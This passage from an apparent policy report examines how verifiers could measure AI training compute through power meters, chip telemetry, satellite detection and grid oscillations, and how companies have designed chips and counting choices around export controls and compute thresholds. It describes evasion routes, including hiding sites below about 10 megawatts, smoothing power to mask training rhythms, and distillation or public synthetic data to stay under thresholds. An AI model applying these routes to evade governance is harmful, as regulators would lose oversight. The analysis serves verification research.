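Placing such a meter on every server would be a large undertaking. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that external meters need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters. A verifier who only needs the site's total can instead meter the few cables that supply the building. That total would include cooling and lighting, and it wouldn't show how much electricity each server used.

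Many servers already have built-in power sensors. *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, a study from RWTH Aachen University, compared them with a high-precision power analyzer. Whole-server sensors agreed with the analyzer, but their readings could be up to a minute late. Sensors on individual processors and GPUs reported promptly but missed part of the extra load. A one-minute delay hardly affects the measured energy of a training run that lasts for weeks, but it makes it much harder to tell from changes in power what the computers are doing.

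### Sensors on the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs measure their own power by passing the current through a small resistor of known resistance and measuring the voltage across it. The program nvidia-smi reports the readings. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested these readings on more than 70 GPUs of over 25 models, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They had physical access to about 20 of the GPUs, so they could compare the readings with an external meter.

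NVIDIA's documentation says its cards' power readings are accurate to within five watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error was usually proportional to the power, at about 5% in either direction, which is 35 watts for an H100 at its 700-watt limit. Some of the discrepancy may come from their meter, which was rated to within 0.5 amperes and 0.1 volts. For a card drawing 300 watts at 12 volts, that allows an error of up to about 3%. Each card's error was very consistent, however, so a verifier could check a card against a good meter once and correct its later readings.

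Timing caused larger errors. The sensors on the A100 and H100 average the power over 25 milliseconds and then record nothing for the next 75. If the chip is busy during the recorded quarter and idle for the rest, the reading is far too high. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that switched between high and low power. When the pattern repeated every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error on the A100 reached 30%.

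They then ran nine ordinary programs, including three AI benchmarks, and calculated each program's energy use from a single run. The average error was 39%. It fell to about 5% when they repeated each program many times, inserted short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of the work, and discarded readings from the first moments.

An inspector couldn't ask a developer to repeat a frontier training run 32 times. But much of the 39% error came from measuring short programs, and over several weeks the sensor would sample most kinds of activity in about the right proportions. The remaining 5% error would also partly cancel across thousands of chips if it varied randomly from chip to chip. Yang and colleagues think this could happen but don't guarantee it.

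NVIDIA's software also keeps a running total of the energy each GPU has used, so subtracting one reading from a later one gives the energy used in between. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because the ordinary power readings are averaged over a second, which is too long to capture brief bursts of work. The power readings can still be wrong on newer equipment. In the test with the laboratory meter, nvidia-smi at times showed an H100 dropping to a low-power state during training when the meter showed no such drop.

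All these readings pass through NVIDIA's software and the operator's computers, so a treaty inspector would want to check them against a meter that the operator doesn't control.

With either instrument, measuring the energy is the easy part of estimating operations. A 5% error in joules produces only a 5% error in the operation count. But the energy needed for 10²⁶ operations differs up to 36-fold between the combinations of chip and format compared earlier, so a more accurate meter would barely reduce the uncertainty.

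### The size at which detection fails

Meters and chip sensors are useful only at sites the verifier already knows about. To find others, the verifier needs methods that work from a distance, which become unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts.

The main evidence comes from a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to show precisely how small a data center the classifier can detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

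A search also needs a low false-positive rate, not only a high detection rate. If the classifier examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimate that there are only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, although they think this is probably an undercount.

The cooling equipment is the reason for the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a site would look like at three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100.

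| H100s | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. A one-megawatt site would have no towers, and all the computers at a 100-kilowatt site would fit into a 12-meter container.

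Aerial photographs show the same exteriors in more detail, but the aircraft needs permission to fly over. Utility records show how much power a site uses, but not what it uses the power for. Computers that run day and night draw steady power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt customer, but it couldn't tell from the size of the load alone whether the customer was training AI models. A one-megawatt customer could also be a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse.

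These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state tried to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out undetected sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They use chip sales to set an upper bound. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its records to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

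The detection limit is also measured in megawatts, so the amount of computing that can go undetected grows as chips improve. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 H100s or 4,000 Rubin GPUs. At 40% utilization in FP8, the H100s would need almost five months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the Rubin GPUs about six weeks.

### Proposed limits that are too small to see

Several proposed agreements would regulate clusters far below 10 megawatts. The table converts their limits into power, assuming that chips run at peak FP8 speed and that each H100 uses one kilowatt and each Rubin GPU 2.5 kilowatts.

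| Proposal | Limit | Consequence | Power with H100s | Power with Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | Monitoring | 16 kW | 5 kW |
| Andrea Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | License | 50 kW | 14 kW |
| Anthony Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | License | 500 kW | 140 kW |
| Andrea Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Prohibition | 5 MW | 1.4 MW |
| Anthony Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibition | 50 MW | 14 MW |

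Only Aguirre's prohibition would apply to sites that satellites can reliably find. Including overhead, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of the load that Koopmanschap and Barten consider indistinguishable from millions of ordinary customers. Remote power measurements therefore could not enforce a limit that low.

Inspectors would have to find such clusters by tracking the chips, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. They think inspections could start right away at sites that states have declared. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. More physical access can often substitute for remote techniques that don't work yet, but states would have to agree to let foreign inspectors in.

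### What outsiders can learn about operation counts

For large sites, an outsider can estimate power within a known margin, but operations leave no trace visible from outside. An outsider can at most estimate how many operations a site could perform. Omaha's 199,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week at 40% utilization. If the power estimate is off by a factor of up to 1.4, the time could range from roughly five to ten days, and a wrong guess about the chips would widen that range. An outsider still couldn't tell whether Google trained a model there during that week, served users, or left some of the chips idle.

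Electricity use is also easier for an outsider to check after the work is finished. The utility keeps a record of the electricity it supplied, which a regulator can consult a year later. The regulator can get the number of operations only from the developer's files, either directly or by reconstructing it.

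## What a power reading reveals about the computation inside

A verifier with a perfectly accurate meter that the operator can't tamper with would know how many joules the computers used and when. The total might show how much computation they did, and changes in power over time might show what kind it was, such as training or inference. Recent experiments suggest that the kind is easier to establish than the amount. Energy puts only a loose limit on the number of operations, while training often produces a recognizable pattern of power use.

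### How much the energy per operation varies

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation varies on one type of chip, NVIDIA's A100. They had the chip multiply square matrices because the exact number of operations is known (2n³ for n-by-n matrices). They tried five numeric formats and six kinds of data, ranging from all zeros to patterns that flip as many bits as possible. They also compared matrices that stayed in the chip's cache with ones it had to fetch from separate memory.

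| What varied | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Numeric format (INT8 to FP32) | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where the data were | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage (estimated, not measured) | about 1.5 |

The combination that used the least energy took 0.786 picojoules (pJ) per operation, and the one that used the most took 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. The values of the numbers affect energy use through the activity factor in the switching-power law, because multiplying zeros changes the state of few wires. The location of the data hardly mattered here, but only because large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect it to matter much more for programs that spend most of their time fetching data.

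Knowing the numeric format removes most of this uncertainty. In FP16, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, so one kilowatt-hour at the chip could power between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

### The computation a verifier can't rule out

Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as a number, β. It is the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the meter reading, divided by the amount the machine could have done at peak speed in its declared format over the same period. If β is 0.5, the verifier can't rule out undeclared work equal to half the machine's full capacity. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work may run in a faster format than the declared one. An A100, for example, has twice the peak speed in INT8 that it has in FP16.

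Uncertainty about the declared work's energy per operation widens β, as does uncertainty about overhead. For example, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on its recent activity. β narrows if each additional operation must use more energy, because the unexplained joules then cover fewer operations. It also narrows if the declared work leaves little spare capacity, and falls to zero if it leaves none.

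For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues put the worst-case β between 0.41 and 1.16. The upper figure assumes that every unknown quantity takes its least favorable value at once, which may be impossible in a real run. It also uses the chip's advertised peak speeds, and falls to 0.91 with the speeds the chip reached in their tests. They measured the lower figure by producing pairs of ten-second runs that a verifier couldn't distinguish by energy use, although one run in each pair did more computation. In the most extreme pair, the difference was 41% of the machine's capacity.

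Both figures rest on the generous assumption that the verifier has already confirmed, without using the meter, that the declared work ran and used the declared format.

These fractions are large compared with legal thresholds. At peak FP16 speed, 10,000 A100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the single-chip results applied to the whole cluster, the verifier could not rule out 10²⁵ undeclared operations at the lower figure, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ at the upper one. The lower amount equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

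Declaring the chips idle wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. By the same formula, the limit for an A100 with no declared work is about 0.26, all of it from the uncertain overhead. Only a reading of zero watts removes the uncertainty, so a meter is much better for confirming that a site is switched off than for counting its operations when it is on.

### Conditions for a tighter limit

The upper limit on β falls to 0.059 if several further conditions hold. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

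| Added condition | Upper limit on β | Can a verifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | Only with other methods, such as re-running some of the work |
| The verifier knows the chip's clock speed and where its data were | Not calculated | Not yet |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips and measures the energy | 0.34 | Only if it knows the clock speed |
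| Any undeclared work resembles a typical AI calculation | 0.071 | No, this is an assumption about the operator |
| The chip was in use throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 | Partly, but this is also an assumption |

Clock speed matters because it indicates the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to establish it. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't alter, the site could lock it, or an antenna near the rack could measure it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. No verifier can use any of these methods yet. Without at least one of them, re-running the declared work achieves almost nothing, and β stays at about 1.

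Re-running also works only if the verifier's chips use nearly the same energy as the operator's. On four A100s, the measurements agreed to within 2–3%. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives the limit of 0.34 in the table. With a gap of 0.2 pJ, which they consider plausible between chips from different makers, the limit would be about 0.54.

The largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on an assumption about the undeclared work. The earlier rows allow for the lowest-energy operations the chip can do, INT8 multiplications of zeros at 0.51 pJ each, which produce nothing useful. For the fourth row, the researchers measured part of a small language model processing real text and found that each operation added at least 2.53 pJ. That is a sensible figure for typical AI work, but they don't claim that all useful computation takes that much energy.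 A domestic regulator might accept the assumption, but in an agreement between rivals, a verifier would have to trust that the other side's undeclared work was typical, and the meter was meant to avoid relying on such trust.

If all the conditions held, the cluster of 10,000 A100s could have performed at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations in 90 days, about a seventh of the EU threshold. About 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead, and measuring overhead directly would reduce β to about 0.03.

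All these numbers come from one chip model, the A100, released in 2020. It can't use FP8 or NVIDIA's four-bit format, so newer chips may have a wider range of energy per operation. The researchers couldn't control the clock speed and had to take the effect of voltage from published figures. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would include cooling and power supply losses, which would make the overhead less certain. They don't yet have a formula for a site with many chips.

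Other evidence could make β smaller. Kimpson and colleagues used only total energy, and a detailed record of power over time might exclude some possibilities. Their most reliable result is the figure of 0.41, because it comes from runs on real hardware, but it applies only to the A100.

### Utilization and power in ordinary training

A regulator dealing with honest companies can use a simpler relationship. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* tests whether utilization predicts a GPU's power draw. The study covers almost 3,000 training runs on six GPUs, five from NVIDIA and one from AMD, with different models, numeric formats and batch sizes. (The batch size is the number of text samples the chip processes together.)

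Power rose roughly linearly with utilization on every GPU. A single line for each GPU predicted power with an average error of about 10%. Separate lines for each combination of numeric format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, close to the difference between repeated runs of the same job. The study used the same runs to fit and test the lines, so errors on new jobs would probably be larger.

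A regulator would need to work in the opposite direction, from power to utilization, which magnifies small errors. With a batch of 128, the A100 averaged 307 watts at 28% utilization. An 11% error, the average for that chip when fitting a single line, is about 34 watts. Each percentage point of utilization adds only about 4.5 watts, so the utilization estimate could be off by 7 or 8 points, or about a quarter of the true value. That error is still within the 30% margin the EU allows in developers' own operation counts.

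Power is a poor guide to operation counts when the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. With a batch of one, the A100's utilization fell to 0.4%, but it still drew 189 watts. At the larger batch size, it did about 70 times as much useful arithmetic per second while drawing 1.6 times the power. Inference often involves such waiting, so a regulator who applied the training figures to a site serving users could greatly overestimate its operations.

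Predicting a declared job's utilization and power draw from its software and the cluster's specifications is a similar task, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of verification with external sensors. The GPU study solves part of this problem for an honest operator with a single chip. Predictions for a large run also require a model of how thousands of chips communicate.

### Recognizing training from a chip's signals

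Training differs from inference in ways that don't depend on the exact number of operations. During inference, data passes through the model in one direction. During training, the chip also works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then updates the parameters. The chip's power and memory use vary in a regular pattern as it repeats these steps.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could recognize the pattern. They recorded nine signals once a second:

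- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and its memory
- how busy the processor and the memory were, and how much memory was in use
- the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer

None of these signals exposes the model or its training data, which should make companies more willing to share the signals. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier made of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a recording through yes-or-no tests of its features.

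The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using 30 seconds of data, and did almost as well with five seconds. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. The classifier needed data on changes over time. Of 286 inference and similar workloads, 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training, so a single average reading would often have misled a verifier.

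The classifier was more accurate on unfamiliar hardware when it had been trained on more GPU models. If it had been trained on only one, its accuracy on another could be poor, often below 50% when it went from a consumer chip to a data-center chip. Its accuracy on a ninth model was 99.8–100% after it had been trained on the other eight. The researchers didn't test chips from AMD, Google or Huawei, or any system with more than eight GPUs. Accuracy also drops when someone deliberately disguises a workload.

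### False alarms when training is rare

Even with an accuracy of 98.2%, most of the classifier's alarms could be false if training is rare among the workloads a verifier monitors. If 1% of 10,000 workloads are training, the classifier should catch about 99 of the 100. It should also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

| Share of 10,000 workloads that are training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
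|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

False alarms were a small problem in Rahman and Tajdari's data because training made up 62% of the runs. They could be a large problem for a cloud company whose customers mostly use its computers for other work.

A verifier could require more certainty before raising an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but let more training go undetected. Monitoring for longer should work better, because a frontier training run lasts for weeks and the classifier needs only seconds. The verifier could then ignore brief alarms and investigate those that persist across many chips. Longer monitoring would help less if the same inference job kept triggering the classifier, because repeated tests would make the same error.

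All nine signals come from the chip itself and pass through software that the operator may control. Rahman and Tajdari therefore specify three protections: a way to read the signals that the operator can't alter, digital signatures showing that the readings came from the right chip, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. A cloud company monitoring its customers already controls much of this equipment. A government monitoring the cloud company lacks that control and would need tamper-resistant hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues note doesn't exist yet.

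### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier can measure a chip's electric current from outside instead of relying on the chip's own signals. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

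Using power readings, one classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't encountered before. The most distinctive sign was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that mostly moves data and requires little arithmetic. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, which suggests that a cheaper instrument would be good enough.

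The result is strong evidence that the current alone is enough to identify training, but it comes from a single GPU. A verifier would also need physical access to the machines and would probably have to stay on site. Colossus 2 has hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors would need many probes unless they monitored only a sample.

### Power swings at whole sites

One meter for a whole site would be much cheaper, and large training runs are often visible in its readings because thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. They may also all wait while the system saves a copy of the model, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

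*EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for new rack power supplies, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly when the chip pauses to communicate. Across a large site, the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds (*Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026)). Power also varies during inference, but *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes this variation as random because it follows users' requests rather than a common schedule.

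These swings are visible even outside the site. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) recounts that the US utility Dominion found an oscillation of about 0.40 cycles per second in a year of precise grid measurements. Its engineers at first mistook the oscillation for a fault in the grid's stability, but it came from AI training. An hourly electricity record would not have shown it, because the swings would have averaged out within each hour.

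Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to automatically find the rhythm of AI training in power readings. Real training runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the method tracks the rhythm's frequency as it drifts. In simulations of ordinary training, it detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required at least two power readings a second, and detection fell to 33% with only one.

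A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained anything. The researchers therefore also combined evidence from successive periods. The combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The data for these tests came from a model, not a real data center. The training part of the model follows published measurements, but the researchers had to design the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common.

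A regular rhythm in a site's power draw is a good reason to ask the operator what was running, but it doesn't prove that the site was training a model. Inference on large batches of stored requests can also repeat at regular intervals, and some equipment can produce regular fluctuations. An A100's power management produces a fluctuation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second when the chip's load varies, a range that includes the rhythm Dominion recorded. Fluctuations from separate chips should partly cancel across a large site, though, whereas those from synchronized training add up. In another case, Dominion traced a two-hour episode of oscillation at nearly 15 cycles per second to backup power units at a data center.

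The rhythm also does not show how much training took place. If an agreement allowed small training runs and prohibited large ones, a verifier who found a rhythm would still have to estimate the number of operations from the total energy, with the wide uncertainty that β describes.

### Smoothing to protect the grid

Grid operators want to eliminate the power swings that would help a verifier. Supply and demand have to stay in balance, and a sudden change of hundreds of megawatts can disturb the voltage for other customers. Data centers therefore have a legitimate reason to smooth their power draw.

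Software can do part of this by staggering work across servers so that their power draw doesn't rise and fall together. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) considers software control a useful first step because it needs no energy storage, but finds it too slow to handle some electrical disturbances, such as those from a grid fault.

Smoothing that filled the pauses with extra power use would make it harder to estimate operations from energy. Suppose a chip's power falls 80% below its peak for a quarter of each training cycle. Its average power is 80% of the peak. Filling the pauses completely would raise the average to 100%, so the chip would use 25% more energy for the same amount of training. A verifier who didn't know about the smoothing would overestimate the operations by 25%.

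Hardware can smooth the power drawn from the grid by storing energy and releasing it when the chips need it. The *EasyRider* design spreads a sudden change in power over 30 seconds or more. Training cycles typically last about a second, so a meter on the grid side would show little sign of them.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that a second meter between the storage and the computers would still record the rhythm. This is practical if the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the storage is inside each rack, as in *EasyRider*, the verifier would also need meters inside the racks, and the operator would have to let inspectors install them.

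## How operators and chip designers respond to each kind of limit

Companies already smooth a data center's power draw to suit the grid, and a legal limit based on measured power would give them more reason to change it. Nobody has yet enforced a power limit designed for AI, so the best record of how companies respond to limits comes from export controls. The United States has restricted exports of computers above a certain speed since before 1993.

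### The MTOPS limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s, American companies needed a license to sell fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, explained that MTOPS measures a computer's raw speed, not how well it runs any particular program.

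Ordinary computers kept reaching the limits. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. By December 2000 the licensing threshold was 28,000. In January 2002 President George W. Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The threshold rose almost sevenfold in the 13 months after December 2000. The main official justification was that such computers were already widely available.

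Buyers could also combine several machines that each fell below the limit. GAO reported in 2000 that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licensing threshold. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS had become an "outdated and invalid" measure, but they didn't agree on a replacement. The Congressional Research Service (2003) still found no consensus on what, if anything, should replace it. In 2006 the Commerce Department switched to a measure based on 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. That measure later suited AI chips poorly, because they do most of their work in narrower formats.

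### The 2022 rule and the chips designed around it

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it met two conditions at once. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other devices, and its total processing performance (TPP) had to be at least 4,800. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

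TPP = 2 × M × b

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × b, where M is its peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits in each number. The 2 is there because each step is two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the format with the highest TPP counts, without any speedup from sparsity. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The older A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit.

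Total processing performance (TPP) corrects for numeric format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The legal thresholds for training runs don't make this correction. NVIDIA's Rubin performs twice as many operations per second with four-bit numbers as with eight-bit ones, but its TPP is 140,000 in both formats.

The other condition was the weak one, because a chip with a slower data connection didn't need a license, however fast its arithmetic was. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the A100 and H100 except for slower connections and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. In *Wafer Wars*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported that the chips performed nearly the same in real AI work and that NVIDIA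 had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s, using software that compensated for the slower connections.

Some Chinese chip designers also slowed their own designs because the foreign factories they relied on could not legally make chips above the limits, according to Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022).

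### Performance density and unused silicon

A year later BIS dropped the condition on data connections, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a limit on performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the density limit stops buyers from matching restricted chips with a larger number of small ones, much as earlier buyers had clustered uncontrolled computers. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, adds that BIS wanted to control slower data-center chips, but a lower TPP limit alone would also have covered obsolete chips and gaming hardware. Density separates the two groups because a modern chip does more work in the same area.

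Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip needs a regular license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lighter procedure applies to chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The table applies the rule to four NVIDIA chips, using published speeds and chip areas. The H100's area of about 814 mm² comes from youngju.dev (2026).

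| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License |
| L4 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No license |

NVIDIA designed the H20 for export after BIS announced the 2023 rule. The H20 has a higher TPP than the L4, but only the L4 needs a license, because it is about a third of the size and has more TPP per unit of area. The H20 is the same size as the H100 but has only 15% of its TPP, which means much of the H20's arithmetic capacity is missing or switched off. Its TPP is also just below 2,400, where the lighter procedure would have applied.

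Within days of the announcement, Patel and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA could not get around the limit by adding blank silicon to lower a chip's density, because the rule accounted for it. They also predicted that NVIDIA would be unable to make another chip for China, but it then made the H20. Their point about silicon seems only partly right. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), BIS tells companies to count the whole area of each logic chip, including any memory built into it, but to leave out separate memory stacks and separate pieces made with older, flat transistors. Adding cheap old silicon therefore wouldn't help. But BIS lists no exclusion for circuits that are present and switched off. If it did exclude them, removing more than 74 mm² from the H20's area would raise its density above 3.2.

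The definition of area also affects the calculated density of newer chips. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) gives the area of NVIDIA's B200 as 1,600 mm², of which 737 mm² is for computing. With a TPP of about 36,000, the B200 has a density of 22.5 over the whole area and 49 over the computing part alone. Both figures are far above the limit, but the definition could determine whether a chip near the limit exceeds it.

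The H20's arithmetic is much slower than the H100's, but its memory is faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. The 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed, which often determines how quickly a chip can generate text. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best designs the rules would allow. The best ones processed a user's prompt 4% faster than a restricted chip and generated the answer 27% faster. Performance metrics combined with other features of a chip's design predicted its speed on real work much more precisely than peak operations per second alone.

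Fixed limits on chips also become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that general-purpose processors were beginning to exceed limits written for AI chips. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to need the lighter procedure.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this change reduced the gap in TPP between the best chip available in the United States and the best one NVIDIA could export from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The rule applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company can't design a new chip to fit the limits,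 as NVIDIA did with the A800, H800 and H20.

### What belongs to a training run

Developers have less need to redesign anything to stay below a threshold on training operations, because the total depends partly on what the law counts. While California's SB 1047 was still a proposal, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned), by a lawyer at the firm Fenwick, listed several techniques that made the count uncertain. The European Commission's later guidelines settle most of these questions, though they don't always close the loophole. The table shows how much each choice could matter for a developer near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

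| Choice | Possible effect on the count | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric format | 10²⁵ four-bit operations would count as 2.5 × 10²⁴ if weighted by bits against a 16-bit standard | No weighting |
| Synthetic data | 2.6 × 10²⁵ with data generation, 6 × 10²⁴ without | Counted unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Distillation | A student may need a small percentage of its teacher's operations | Teacher's training not counted |
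| Merging two models' parameters | Two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ make 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Both runs counted |
| Several separate models used together | Six runs of 6 × 10²⁴ make 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No clear rule for adding them |

In the synthetic-data example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a model of the same size. Training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer keeps one generated token in ten, generation takes another 2 × 10²⁵. The developer could legally leave the generation operations out of the count by making the data public. Publishing the data might benefit other researchers, but it would not make the model any less capable.

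Distillation leaves a wider gap. Harned describes a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10²⁵ operations but never offers it in the EU. The company instead sells a student model there, distilled from the teacher and trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could still designate the student because of its capabilities, but it would first have to learn of them.

Using several models together is the least settled case. Harned cites researchers who combined six openly available models so that each could draw on the others' answers. The models' parameters remained separate, so the rule on merging doesn't obviously apply. The combined models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that approximates which answers people prefer. The result is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

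State laws in the United States answer fewer of these questions, and New York's no longer has a provision on distilled models.

Thresholds on computing speed have a similar problem when they apply only to single sites. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, but only if they were in a single data center. Harned notes that SB 1047 used the same speed without requiring a single site. The difference matters more as developers learn to train one model across several locations.

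### Which watts a rule counts

A rule written in megawatts has to specify whose electricity it covers, where to measure it and over what period. These choices can produce very different figures for the same site. For example, a hypothetical site has computing equipment rated at 42 megawatts, and the whole facility needs 1.2 times as much at peak. The owner has contracted for 35 megawatts from the grid and runs gas turbines that supply a constant 16 megawatts. Average consumption is 60–80% of the peak, the range Epoch AI finds typical.

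| Measure | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Rated computing equipment | 42 |
| Peak demand of the whole facility | 50 |
| Contracted grid supply | 35 |
| Average consumption | 30–40 |
| Average consumption from the grid | 14–24 |

Only the site's peak demand reaches a 50-megawatt threshold. The other figures are also accurate, and the owner can cite whichever one the law names. A utility that reported average grid consumption to an AI regulator would put the site at about 20 megawatts.

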